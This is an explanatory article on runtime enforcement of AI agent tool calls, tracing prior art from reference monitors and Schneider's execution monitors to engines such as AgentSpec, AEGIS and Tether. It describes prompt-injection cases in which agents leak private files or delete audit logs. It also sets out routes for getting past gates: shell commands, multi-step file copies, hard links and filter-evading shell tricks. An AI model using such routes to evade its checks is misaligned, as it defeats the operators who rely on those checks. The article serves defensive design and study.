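# Runtime enforcement of AI agent tool calls and its prior art in runtime assurance, Simplex, shielding and reachability

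## How a tool-calling agent acts and what it means to enforce a policy on it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools. The model by itself only produces text. To send an email, move money or delete a file, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request with a tool name and arguments, and ordinary software outside the model executes the request. Runtime enforcement adds a check between the request and its execution. A component compares each proposed call with a policy, then allows it, refuses it or replaces it with another call. Engineers have long put the same kind of check on other systems they could not fully trust, such as user programs on shared computers and learned controllers in robots. Much, but not all, of what they learned applies to agents.

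### The loop and the gap in it

In each round, the model receives a prompt containing the user's request, a description of the available tools and a record of previous steps. It either answers the user or writes a tool call. The surrounding software parses the call, runs the tool and appends the result to the prompt, then the next round begins. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle and notes that one tool's output becomes part of the text from which the model chooses its next tool and arguments. Anyone who writes a file or web page that the agent reads can therefore influence what the agent does next.

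A tool call has no effect until the outside software runs it. Before then, it is only data, consisting of a name and some arguments. A *gate* is a component that checks the call at this point, and it needs no access to the model's weights or reasoning. Rule engines such as AgentSpec already work this way. Doshi and colleagues want every call to pass such a check, run by something independent of the agent, because a model may not follow the rules in its prompt.

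They describe a case on GitHub in which injected instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents in a public commit or pull request. An agent may have good reason to read private files or to publish code, so a check on each call alone could easily have allowed both, even though the two calls in sequence leaked the files.

Such failures can happen without an attacker. Doshi and colleagues constructed an example in which a calendar agent moves a work meeting that clashes with the user's medical appointment, and its email to the user's coworkers reveals what the appointment is for.

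### An office assistant with four policies

Suppose an office assistant has five tools: `read_file`, `send_email`, `transfer`, `delete_file` and `stop`. The last of these ends the current task and has no effect outside the agent. The assistant works under four policies:

- *Revocation.* After the user revokes access, the assistant sends no email.
- *Spending cap.* Transfers to any one payee total at most $1,000 a day.
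- *Privacy.* No email carries personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- *Confirmation.* An email to the payee eventually confirms every payment.

The example adapts one from *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), in which an email and payments assistant has close versions of the revocation, spending and privacy rules. The confirmation rule comes from a counterexample in the same paper.

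A *trace* is the ordered record of calls and results so far. Suppose the assistant read an invoice this morning, paid a supplier, Acme, $600, and now proposes to transfer another $500 to Acme. The new call is under the limit on its own, but only the trace shows that it would bring the day's total to $1,100. The trace must also persist across tasks. If the gate began a new record after every `stop`, the assistant could pay Acme $600 in each task.

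Enforcing each policy requires different information. Revocation requires one bit, set when the user withdraws access. The spending cap requires a running total for each payee and day, plus a clock that the agent cannot set, so Ray's version includes a trusted clock. The privacy rule is harder to enforce because whether a text contains personal data depends on its meaning. Ray uses a fallible judge to score each email, so any guarantee about the privacy rule holds only as far as the judge is right.

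### Safety and liveness

The confirmation rule differs in kind from the other three. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, found that programs with several processes running at once needed two kinds of proof, one for safety properties and one for liveness properties. A *safety* property states that something will not happen, and a *liveness* property states that something must happen. In his example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. An example of a safety property is that the first process never adds a message to a full buffer. An example of a liveness property is that a program terminates when its input is correct.

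Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence σ, where a run that ends counts as repeating its last state forever, and a property P as a set of such sequences. Write σᵢ for the first i entries of σ. Then P is a safety property if, for every σ,

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every infinite continuation β.

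So if an execution breaks the rule, it does so at some identifiable point, and nothing that comes afterwards can repair it. P is a liveness property if

for every finite α there is an infinite β such that αβ ∈ P.

Here no finite beginning is ever hopeless.

The spending cap is a safety property. Once $1,100 has gone to Acme in one day, no later call can reduce the total sent that day, and even a refund leaves the breach in the record. Revocation is also a safety property, and so is privacy if we take the judge's verdicts as given. Confirmation is a liveness property. Even if a payment has gone a month without its email, the assistant could still send the email tomorrow, so a monitor watching the trace can never report a definite violation.

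One can often replace an unenforceable rule with a slightly different one that is enforceable. "The assistant confirms each payment before it makes the next transfer" is a safety property, because making a second transfer while the first is unconfirmed is an observable breach that no later action can undo. But this rule forbids the assistant to pay two invoices and then confirm both, and it does not require the assistant to confirm the last payment.

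Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part is the smallest safety property that contains P. The liveness part is the set of all executions except those that satisfy the safety part but violate P. This decomposition is useful for office rules, which tend to combine safety and liveness requirements. Doshi and colleagues want each calendar update to be directly followed by one email to every attendee. A gate can check the safety requirement, that no other call comes between the update and the emails, call by call. The liveness requirement is that the emails are eventually sent, and a gate cannot make an idle agent send them by refusing calls.

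### Soundness, transparency and the fallback

A gate is *sound* if every trace it lets through complies with the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It is *transparent* if it passes every call in a compliant trace unchanged. Either property is trivial to achieve without the other, since a gate that blocks every call is sound and one that allows every call is transparent.

A plausible gate for the spending cap can easily lack one of these properties. A gate that refuses any single transfer above $1,000 is unsound because it allows two transfers of $600. A gate that also refuses any second payment to the same payee on the same day is sound, but it blocks a $200 payment to Acme that follows a $300 one. A gate that keeps a running total and refuses exactly the transfers that would push it past $1,000 has both properties. Ray, building on Fred Schneider's earlier work on execution monitors, proves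 that no gate can have both for the confirmation rule.

A weaker form of transparency can be measured. Ray defines the *utility loss* of a gate as the probability that it alters a call when the proposed call was compliant. For a policy like privacy, where the judge sometimes errs, a designer can trade utility loss against the rate of missed violations.

When the gate refuses a call, the system takes another action in its place, called the *fallback*. For the office assistant, the obvious fallback is to do nothing or to call `stop`. In Ray's model, this always works for safety properties if the policy can be satisfied at all, because an action without external effect adds nothing to the record of effects and so cannot make an acceptable record unacceptable. Ray notes that the result ignores delays, retries and whatever the agent does differently after a refusal.

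Doing nothing can do more harm outside the office. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the case of an agent that is driving a car towards an obstacle at high speed and crashes because it refuses to steer. Even in the office, doing nothing can leave a task half done. If the assistant has paid Acme and the user then revokes access, the gate has to block the confirming email, and the payment stays unconfirmed. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, point out that a system may block individual unsafe actions without ensuring that the whole task ends safely. They count a task as a success only if the agent completes it correctly and its whole plan satisfies the safety property.

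### The reference monitor

A sound gate is of little use if the agent can bypass or rewrite it. James P. Anderson and a panel of specialists faced this problem in 1972, when they advised the US Air Force on shared computers that held classified files and also served users without full clearance. They assumed that a malicious user could write and run any program on the machine.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended a *reference monitor*. Whenever a program refers to another program, a file or a device, a mechanism checks the reference against a list of what that user may do. The second volume, Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, credits the idea to Lampson and to Graham and Denning, among others. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

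- It is *always invoked*. If some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It is *tamper-proof*. Anyone who can alter the check can switch it off.
- It is *small enough to verify*. People must be able to analyse and test it completely, because otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it works in every case.

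Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware restricted each user's program to its own memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that check suspended, even when working on the user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the checking mechanism, it was far too large to analyse completely, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including its supporting software. Several exercises in breaking into the system had already succeeded, so it was not tamperproof either.

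The requirements apply to tool calls almost unchanged, and they are easy to break. If the assistant also had a tool for running code, it could send mail from a script, bypassing a gate on `send_email`. If `delete_file` can reach the folder where the gate keeps its policy or its running totals, the gate is not tamper-proof. A short program that adds up transfers can be small enough to verify, but a second language model that judges each call cannot be verified, however well it scores, because nobody can test it on every input. Doshi and colleagues object to such model-based safeguards on similar grounds, arguing that they raise the chance of catching an attack but that a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once.

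Anderson also doubted that anyone could make a finished system secure by adding protection afterwards. Adding a gate after the model is built does little harm to security, because the model can act only through the software around it. But the doubt applies fully to that software, whose builders have to route every path to every tool through the gate.

Anderson's mechanism compares a single access with a list of authorised accesses. The office assistant's spending cap also depends on what happened earlier in the day, so the gate has to store information about the trace and protect that information as well.

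### Monitor, fallback, intervention

Control engineers call the whole arrangement a *safety filter*. Pandya and colleagues divide it into three parts (π, Δ, φ), as does *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a tutorial on control methods. The fallback policy π supplies an action that keeps the system safe. The monitor Δ estimates whether a proposed action would keep the system safe in the present situation. The intervention scheme φ determines the executed action from the monitor's output. The simplest scheme executes the proposed action if Δ is positive and the fallback action otherwise.

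For the spending cap, Δ can be $1,000 minus the total the payee would have received after the call, where zero is acceptable. The proposed $500 transfer to Acme gives Δ = −$100, so φ replaces it with `stop`. A less restrictive φ could reduce the transfer to $400, which keeps the total within the cap, but the user may not have wanted a partial payment.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* gives three conditions under which this scheme guarantees safety: the system starts in a situation that the fallback can keep safe, the filter rejects every proposed action that fails the monitor, and the fallback's own actions pass the monitor. Safety then carries forward one step at a time, because each action that runs has passed the monitor and leaves the system where the fallback still works. The set of situations from which the fallback can keep the system safe is the *recoverable region*.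 For a car, it includes the combinations of speed and distance at which the car can still brake in time. For the spending cap, it is every trace whose totals are within the limit, since `stop` never raises a total.

### Where tool calls differ from steering

Much of the theory of safety filters grew up around vehicles and robots, and two of its habits fit tool calls badly.

A vehicle controller issues many small corrections, so there is usually time for the next one to make up for a slight error. Many tool calls can't be corrected this way. A later call usually can't withdraw an email that has reached someone's inbox, and Dantas and colleagues list unauthorised payments and misconfigured software deployments among the mistakes that an agent may be unable to reverse. The gate therefore has to be right before the call runs. The difference from vehicle control is one of degree, since some calls,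 such as `read_file`, change nothing. Designers can also reduce it; for example, `delete_file` could move files to a bin that someone empties a month later.

The other habit is to rely on equations. Physics predicts where a given steering angle takes a car, so an engineer can compute in advance which states end in a collision. No equation predicts what a file will contain or what a recipient will do with an email. Pandya and colleagues model the agent and its surroundings as a control problem, but the agent does not in general know the true state of the world or how that state changes. They therefore train their monitor and fallback on the outcomes of simulated runs, which are less certain than a calculation. The alternative is to reason about an *abstraction*, a handful of facts such as "access revoked" or "payment awaiting confirmation", but the guarantee then covers only what those facts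 capture. Some policies avoid this difficulty. The spending cap depends only on amounts, payees and dates, all of which pass through the gate or come from its clock, so the gate can enforce the cap using addition, with no other model of the world.

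## AgentSpec and the rule engines that now check tool calls

A running total and one comparison can enforce the office assistant's spending cap, but someone has to write that check and connect it to the agent. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small rule language for writing such checks, with software that applies them while the agent runs. Other engines followed, including several that large vendors released in 2026. They differ most in whether a rule can examine the call alone, the text inside its arguments, or the effects of everything the agent has done so far.

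### How a rule stops a transfer

An AgentSpec rule consists of a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as the agent being about to use a certain tool. The check is a list of true-or-false conditions, called predicates. If all of them are true when the event occurs, the enforcement takes effect. Wang and colleagues give a rule that asks the user before any transfer to someone outside the family, and the spending cap fits the same form:

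```
rule @daily_payee_cap
trigger transfer
check
    over_daily_cap(1000)
enforce
    stop
end
```

The language does not define `over_daily_cap`. A developer writes it as a Python function, which here returns true when

paid_today(payee) + amount > 1000.

The second Acme transfer would exceed the cap, so the predicate is true and the rule ends the task, blocking the payment.

Most of the checking therefore happens in the predicate. AgentSpec gives it the user's request and the *trajectory*, meaning the states and actions so far. A trajectory covers only one request, so the developer also has to supply the protected record of the day's payments to enforce the cap.

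Besides `stop`, the language has three enforcements. `user_inspection` lets the user decide whether the action goes ahead, which changes the policy to "at most $1,000 a day unless the user agrees to more". `invoke_action` runs a predetermined action. `llm_self_examine` sends the model a notice that it has broken a rule, and the model proposes something else, perhaps a transfer of $400. In the formal definition, this corrected action runs without passing through the rules again, so a sound gate needs to check it like any other call.

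Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec on LangChain, a widely used agent framework. A single LangChain function advances the agent's loop by one step, and AgentSpec intercepts it at three points: before a tool runs, after the tool returns a result, and when the agent finishes the task. AgentSpec checks the cap at the first point. The model writes the transfer request, LangChain parses it, and AgentSpec evaluates the predicates before the payment tool receives anything. Other frameworks have similar functions, so the method is not limited to LangChain, but it covers only calls that go through the intercepted function.

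### Tests on code, household robots and cars

For the code test, Wang and colleagues gave an agent 750 harmful instructions from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark that covers 25 kinds of risk with 30 instructions each. They wrote one rule for each kind of risk, based on the benchmark's descriptions. Whenever a rule flagged a program, they acted as the user and decided whether to let it run.

The paper's counts for the 25 categories add up to 422 programs that the agent tried to run, of which the rules flagged 333. In two categories, with 58 programs between them, the agent had left out the flaw that the instruction asked for, so there was nothing to flag. Without those two, the rules caught 333 of 364 programs, or 91%, which fits the paper's claim of "over 90%". Most of the misses were side-channel vulnerabilities, where the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs. The rules also raised false alarms.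 The authors judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run, including all 24 flagged for unsafe deserialization (rebuilding program objects from stored data). Every instruction in the benchmark is harmful, so the test can't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

The household test used SafeAgentBench, which gives an agent controlling a robot arm both safe and hazardous tasks. One hazardous task is to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. Without rules, the agent completed 79% of the hazardous tasks in the worst of ten categories. With 12 rules covering 250 hazardous cases, it completed none in any category, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A single rule, which lets the robot pour only onto things listed as safe to get wet, covered 96 of the hazardous cases.

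The driving test used Apollo, a software system for autonomous cars. The rules adjusted its motion planner. For example, if another vehicle came within 10 metres, a rule set new distances for following, yielding and overtaking. Every run complied with traffic law. But there were only eight scenarios, and Wang and colleagues took both the scenarios and the rules from FixDrive, an earlier project. The result is therefore better evidence that AgentSpec can express such rules than that the rules would work on unfamiliar roads.

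The checks add little delay. Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average. Evaluating predicates took 2.83 milliseconds for code and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, while whole runs took 25.4 and 9.82 seconds respectively. But if a rule requires an answer from the user, the delay depends on how long the user takes to respond.

Dantas and colleagues rate AgentSpec's evidence at moderate risk of bias, along with other peer-reviewed studies that have clear methods but use curated benchmarks and lack independent replication. The rating seems fair. The tests show that the mechanism works when the rule's author knows the hazard in advance.

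### Rules on a single call

Progent, another engine from 2025, limits an agent to the permissions it needs. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes Progent's policies as symbolic rules over tool names and arguments. When someone changes a policy, Progent checks whether the change narrows or widens the set of permitted calls. It does this with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. The check can catch an edit that looks harmless but grants a new power. For the office assistant, such rules could restrict `send_email` to approved recipients and `transfer` to amounts up to $1,000, but a limit on each transfer cannot enforce the daily cap because several permitted transfers could together exceed it.

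*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) inspects the text inside the arguments more closely. In the paper's example, an agent asked to summarize customer feedback follows injected instructions and sends the database a query that also deletes the audit log. The agent is allowed to use the tool, so the danger is only in the argument. AEGIS modifies the client library the agent uses to call the model, so it can hold each tool call and send it to a separate server. The server extracts every string from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, compares the strings with 22 patterns for threats such as SQL injection, shell injection and leaked personal data, and then checks the call against the operator's policies. It can allow the call, block it or hold it for a person to review, which suspends the agent for up to five minutes.

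AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a suite that Yuan and colleagues compiled from known techniques. Some attacks hid harmful text inside nested arguments, which AEGIS found at levels 9 and 20. It treated an argument with 50 levels as suspicious because it could not scan all of it. It wrongly blocked six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries containing an "OR" that resembled an injection. The median delay was about 8 milliseconds. Like the AgentSpec code test, this one checks patterns against the kinds of attack they were written for, and Yuan and colleagues accept that new variants may get past them. Better patterns would not help enforce the spending cap, because the text of a transfer does not include the day's earlier payments.

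### A leak spread over three commands

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give an example that no rule on a single call can handle. A coding agent may read a confidential inventory, `data/servers.csv`, for local checks, and may upload status reports to GitHub, but the inventory must not go there. The agent proposes three commands:

1. Upload `scratch/report.txt` to GitHub.
2. Copy `data/servers.csv` to `scratch/report.txt`.
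3. Upload `scratch/report.txt` to GitHub.

The first and third commands are identical, so a gate that examines one call at a time must treat them alike. It would either block both and refuse a harmless report, or allow both and leak the inventory. It also cannot block the copy, because copying the file within the machine breaks no rule. For this policy, a gate without memory cannot be both sound and transparent, whatever language its rules are written in.

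Tether solves the problem by keeping a security label for every file. Write σ(f) for the label of file f, and order the labels from Public up to Secret. Copying file f to file g sets

σ(g) = σ(f),

leaving aside a further label for the folder. An upload of f may go ahead only if σ(f) is Public. The first upload passes. The copy then makes the report Sensitive, so the second upload fails. The same rule works if the agent goes through any number of temporary files, because each copy carries the label along.

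The agent could also read the inventory and retype it, so Tether keeps a label T for the agent's own context. Reading and writing update the labels as follows, where ⊔ takes the stricter of two labels:

read f: T becomes T ⊔ σ(f)
write g: σ(g) becomes σ(g) ⊔ T.

After the agent reads something Sensitive, whatever it writes also counts as Sensitive, so the full upload rule checks T as well as the file's label.

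The policy language is part of Lean 4, a programming language that can also check proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their policy for action sequences of any length, including that Secret data never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start. The proofs cover abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", so they hold for a real machine only if Tether correctly identifies which of these actions a command performed. That step has no proof, but the researchers tested it with randomly generated file operations and an attacking agent, and found gaps such as hard links, which give one file a second name. Over three versions, the attacking agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero.

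On recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether stopped all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). The test favored Tether because Sistla and colleagues counted only runs in which it could trace and model every action, and they had refined the policy on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones. They also tested Auto Mode, the feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command. It caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the harmless runs. When they gave it Tether's policy as text, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the harmless runs, a lower rate than Tether's.

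### The shell and other routes to an effect

A general shell tool, like any tool that runs code, lets an agent bypass a rule on `send_email` because it accepts any command as a string. The command `python tidy.py` can read a folder, delete half of it and contact a server, and none of this appears in the string. Conversely, the same effect can be produced in many ways. Sistla and colleagues list ordinary copy commands, chains of programs, symbolic links and direct transfers inside the operating system as ways to move the same data from one file to another.

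Engines that read the text of a command can only block these spellings one at a time, with a new pattern for each. Wang and colleagues suggest that an AgentSpec predicate could detect file deletion by looking for the `rm` command in the agent's Python code, but Python can delete files without it. AEGIS has a pattern for commands that use a shell variable in place of spaces, a common trick for getting past filters.

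Tether checks a command's effects before any files are lost or data is sent. It runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds outgoing network traffic at a proxy, a program between the command and the network. If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

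This removes much of the guesswork from interpreting commands, but it introduces new errors. Tether can detect that a process read one file and then wrote another, but not whether any data passed between them, so it treats the second file as containing data from the first. A search through every file in a folder therefore counts as reading any secret files there, which caused 17 of the 74 false alarms. Tracing also stops when the main command ends, so a policy has to forbid programs that keep running in the background. The prototype can read encrypted web traffic only when it goes to the simulated services in the tests.

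The other engines have wider gaps. Yuan and colleagues state that AEGIS does not defend against calls that bypass its modified client library. Zhang and colleagues assume that no action can have an outside effect without passing their check. Anderson's first requirement for a reference monitor was that it is always invoked, and for a tool-calling agent this matters more than the choice of rule language. An agent with a shell can send email without calling `send_email`, so a crude rule that covers every way of sending email is more effective at stopping forbidden emails than an elegant rule that covers only that tool.

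An engineer can get this coverage by moving the check down to the operating system, as Tether does, or by not giving the agent a general tool. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the second approach. The study tested a medical records assistant, running on GPT-5 without guardrails, with two sets of tools. When the assistant wrote its own web requests with two generic tools, it broke at least one checkable requirement in 39% of tasks. With eight specific tools instead, it did so in 23%. Narrow tools also make a gate easier to write, because the tool's name already indicates what the call will do.

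Vendors have started to ship engines that combine these approaches. Amazon Web Services introduced Dogwood in August 2026 and Strands Box in October, and NVIDIA presented OpenShell in September. Sistla and colleagues, whose own system is a rival, describe all three:

- **Dogwood** extends Cedar, a language for access rules that judges one request at a time, with conditions on the history of tool calls. It can keep counts and enforce rate limits, which brings it closer to the spending cap than Tether, whose labels cannot hold a running total.
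- **Strands Box** puts Dogwood inside a sandbox and applies it to shell, Python and network actions. Its built-in shell cannot run arbitrary Linux programs.
- **OpenShell** confines the agent to permitted parts of the file system and filters its network traffic. It keeps no record from one action to the next.

According to Sistla and colleagues, none of the three attaches a lasting label to a file. A Dogwood policy has to reconstruct a leak from a fixed number of steps in the event log, so a longer chain of copies could escape detection. Sistla and colleagues could not run Dogwood and Strands Box on their benchmarks, partly because of the restricted shell, so this comparison is based on the designs, not measured results. The restriction also helps, because a shell with few commands has fewer effects to account for.

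### Where the policies come from

Every engine described so far needs someone to decide what to forbid. Doshi and colleagues propose deriving the rules with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Safety engineers in aviation and other high-risk fields use STPA to find harm that arises when parts interact, even if no part has failed. This suits agents whose calls are harmless individually but can cause harm together.

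The analyst first identifies the people the agent affects and what each of them values. For the calendar agent, these include the user, who values privacy, and the other people at the meeting, who want to hear of changes promptly. A loss is a violation of one of these values, such as the exposure of private information. The analyst then asks which system behaviour could cause each loss, decides which losses are serious enough to prevent, and writes a requirement for each of those. Finally, the analyst makes each requirement precise enough for a program to check. For example, "Notification emails must not include private information" becomes a rule that event details are private to anyone not attending, that information derived from them is at least as private, and that no email may carry such data to someone outside the event.

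Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules into four groups: those that forbid a data flow or sequence of calls, those that require one, those that allow one without asking the user, and those that allow one only if the user confirms. This reserves confirmation for doubtful or high-stakes actions, since people who face constant requests learn to click through them. The rules depend on labels that mark which data is private and which tools can send it out. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, makes such labels optional, and Doshi and colleagues want to make them compulsory. They have so far tested the idea only in Alloy, a tool that searches every run of a model up to a set length. It found leaks without the rules and none with them. They plan to build an engine that applies the rules to a live agent.

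Hong and colleagues asked how much of a written policy a program can check. They reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety or security rules, and another 24% gave only goals such as refusing "anything unsafe". They then went sentence by sentence through the policies for an airline's customer-service agent, a voice assistant for cars and the medical-records assistant. Of the 126 sentences that were requirements on the agent, they judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 (74%) without a model's judgement.

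| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 51 | 42 |
| Car voice assistant | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 |

The total depends on where the policies came from. Code could enforce 86% of the requirements in the airline and car policies, which came with their benchmarks. The medical benchmark had no such policy, so Hong and colleagues had language models generate one, partly through an automated form of STPA. Code could enforce only 60% of that policy's requirements. Reaching even 60% would require expert help, because ten of the 34 enforceable requirements needed medical knowledge the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

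The remaining requirements concerned tone, invented information, the order of a conversation, or common sense. One prohibited the airline agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it, which a program cannot easily detect. A designer can replace this with a cruder rule that a program can check, such as keeping the compensation tool locked until the customer replies with the single word "compensation". Customers may find that annoying.

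Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only simple measures, mostly checks on a call's arguments. The other five needed rules about the order of calls or the flow of information. A simple check can look up the history it needs in an airline's database, which already records who owns a ticket and whether the flight has left. Similarly, a payment tool could enforce the office assistant's cap by checking the bank's records. In the copied-file example, no such database records where the scratch file's contents came from, so Tether has to track that itself.

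When the policy was only in the prompt, the agents broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model, the tools and whether the user was trying to cause a violation. Adding the checks necessarily reduced the measured rate to zero, because the same checks blocked violations and counted them. Task success did not fall in any of the three settings.

Language models can also draft the rules, with mixed results. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from a few examples. The rules caught 87% of the risky programs, but a rule might protect only the files named in the examples. For the robot, o1 turned a guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, even onto houseplants. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language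 kept the intended meaning.

ActGov, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a solver to check drafted rules before they take effect. A model proposes the rules from descriptions of the tools, harmless runs and past failures. The solver searches for any combination of facts under which the rules would allow something that a fixed list of safety statements forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules, and an administrator confirms the final set. The solver can only test against the statements on the list, so it misses any hazard that nobody wrote down. ActGov also uses a model during operation to establish some of the facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If the model gets such a fact wrong, rules that passed every check can still allow a harmful call.

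## Schneider's execution monitors and the policies that blocking can enforce

Rule engines examine different things, from a call's arguments to the files a command touches, but most of them can only let a call run or stop it. This limits the policies they can enforce, however well the rules are written. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out this limit for ordinary programs. Later researchers asked how much a monitor gains if it can also delay or add actions, and Ray applied the question to tool calls, where an executed action often can't be undone.

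### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider considered mechanisms that watch a program's steps one at a time and terminate the program when it is about to break the policy. He called this class EM, for execution monitoring. It includes firewalls and reference monitors but not compilers and theorem provers, which analyse the program's text and can take into account every run it might make. An execution monitor can use only the steps so far in a single run.

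The monitor therefore has to evaluate each run without comparing it to others. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor can't let it continue, even if later steps could repair it, because the program might stop before reaching them. If the monitor rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps. The policies that meet all these conditions are safety properties, so no monitor of this class can enforce any other kind of policy.

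An execution monitor can't enforce an exact ban on leaks. An email reveals something about a file if the email would have been different had the file been different, and a monitor can't determine that from a single run. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter safety property that implies there are none. Tether's file labels are an example, since they also stop some uploads that would leak nothing. More precise tracking could reduce these false alarms, but a monitor that sees one run at a time can't eliminate them without missing some leaks.

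Safety properties are convenient to combine because several monitors watching the same program enforce all of their policies. The office assistant can therefore have one check for revocation and another for the spending cap, and their authors don't need to coordinate.

### A security automaton for revocation

Schneider specified these policies with a *security automaton*, which consists of

- a countable set Q of states,
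- a set Q₀ ⊆ Q of initial states,
- a set I of input symbols, such as tool calls and events, and
- a transition function δ: Q × I → 2^Q, which gives the states that may follow a state and an input.

The monitor keeps a set Q′ of current states, which starts as Q₀. On input s, Q′ becomes the union of δ(q, s) over all q in Q′. If no current state has a transition on s, the new set is empty and the monitor stops the program before the step runs.

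His first example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. With the names changed, the same two-state automaton enforces the office assistant's revocation policy:

| Current state | User revokes access | `send_email` | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active (initial) | Revoked | Active | Active |
| Revoked | Revoked | No transition | Revoked |

Suppose the assistant sends an email, the user revokes access, and the assistant then reads a file and proposes a second email. The automaton stays in Active after the first email, moves to Revoked when the user revokes access, and stays there while the assistant reads the file. Revoked has no transition for sending an email, so the second email doesn't go out.

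Schneider's monitor would end the program at this point. A gate for tool calls can instead leave the automaton in Revoked, report the refusal to the agent and wait for another proposal. Schneider also considered monitors that can notify the program. If such a monitor can still stop the program, it enforces the same policies as one that can only stop it. If it must always notify the program instead of stopping it, it enforces fewer, because under some policies a trace can reach a point where no next step is acceptable. The office assistant avoids this problem because it can always call `stop`.

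The spending cap needs a different state for every combination of totals, which would be hopeless to draw. Schneider suggests storing the state in variables and writing the transitions as guarded commands, each with a condition and an update:

transfer(payee, amount) and paid[payee, day] + amount ≤ 1000 → add amount to paid[payee, day]

any call other than transfer → no change

If neither condition holds, as for the second Acme transfer, the automaton has no transition and the gate refuses the call.

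In another of Schneider's examples, which is closer to the confirmation rule, a seller whose customer has paid may take no action except to deliver the service. An automaton can enforce this, but the seller can still keep the money and do nothing. Schneider points out that no automaton can enforce the stronger policy that payment guarantees service, because that policy is not a safety property.

### Edit automata and delayed actions

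*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) extends what a monitor can do by treating it as an editor that receives the program's stream of actions and outputs a possibly different one. A *truncation automaton* can only stop the program, like Schneider's monitors. A *suppression automaton* can also drop individual actions, and an *insertion automaton* can add them. An *edit automaton* can do all of these, so it can hold an action back and release it later.

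How much these powers help depends on how strictly we define transparency. Under the strict definition, which Ligatti and colleagues call precise enforcement, the monitor must release each action of a compliant run before it reads the next. If the program may propose any sequence of actions, all four kinds of automaton then enforce exactly the safety properties. To see why, suppose the actions so far break the policy but a later action could repair it. The monitor has to change something now in case the repair never comes, but if it does come, the monitor has altered a run that would have complied.

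The looser definition, effective enforcement, requires only that the output of a compliant run be equivalent to its input. One of their examples is a San Francisco cable car, whose passengers must show a ticket either before or after boarding. If someone boards without showing one, an insertion automaton adds the action of showing a ticket to the driver. If the passenger then shows it anyway, the output is still equivalent to the input, because showing a ticket twice is equivalent to showing it once.

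Under this definition, an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs, as long as the empty run complies and a program can compute whether any given run does. The automaton holds back every action until the sequence so far complies, then releases what it has held. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate this with a market where shoppers have to pay for the apples they take. When a shopper takes three apples, the automaton holds that action. If the shopper pays for three apples next, it releases both actions together, but if the shopper does anything else, it issues a warning and cancels the purchase.

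The same method enforces the office assistant's confirmation rule. The automaton holds the payment to Acme until the assistant sends the confirming email, then releases both. If the assistant never sends the email, the automaton never releases the payment, so no confirmation is needed.

This works only if the program can continue without the result of the held action. Ligatti and colleagues recommend the strict definition for interactive programs, where an action often has to return a value before the program continues, and a tool-calling agent is such a program. If the transfer tool returns a receipt number that the agent needs for the email, the agent can't send the email because the automaton is holding the payment until the email is sent.

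Later models represent results directly. In *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model*, Reddy (2009) studied monitors that return a result for every action and found that they enforce all safety policies and some others, including some nontrivial liveness policies. In *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results*, Ligatti and Reddy (2010) describe automata that can transform results as well as actions. For the office assistant, such a monitor could remove personal data from a file before the model reads it, which might be easier than checking every email afterwards.

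A monitor can also enforce more if something else restricts what the program can do. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a policy that a program must close its open resources before it exits, which isn't a safety property. If a tool has already edited the program to close everything at every exit, even a truncation automaton can enforce the policy while letting the program open resources freely. An engineer could do the same for the confirmation rule by replacing `transfer` with a tool whose code makes the payment and then sends the email. The gate would no longer rely on the agent to send the email, but the guarantee would depend on the tool's code and the mail server.

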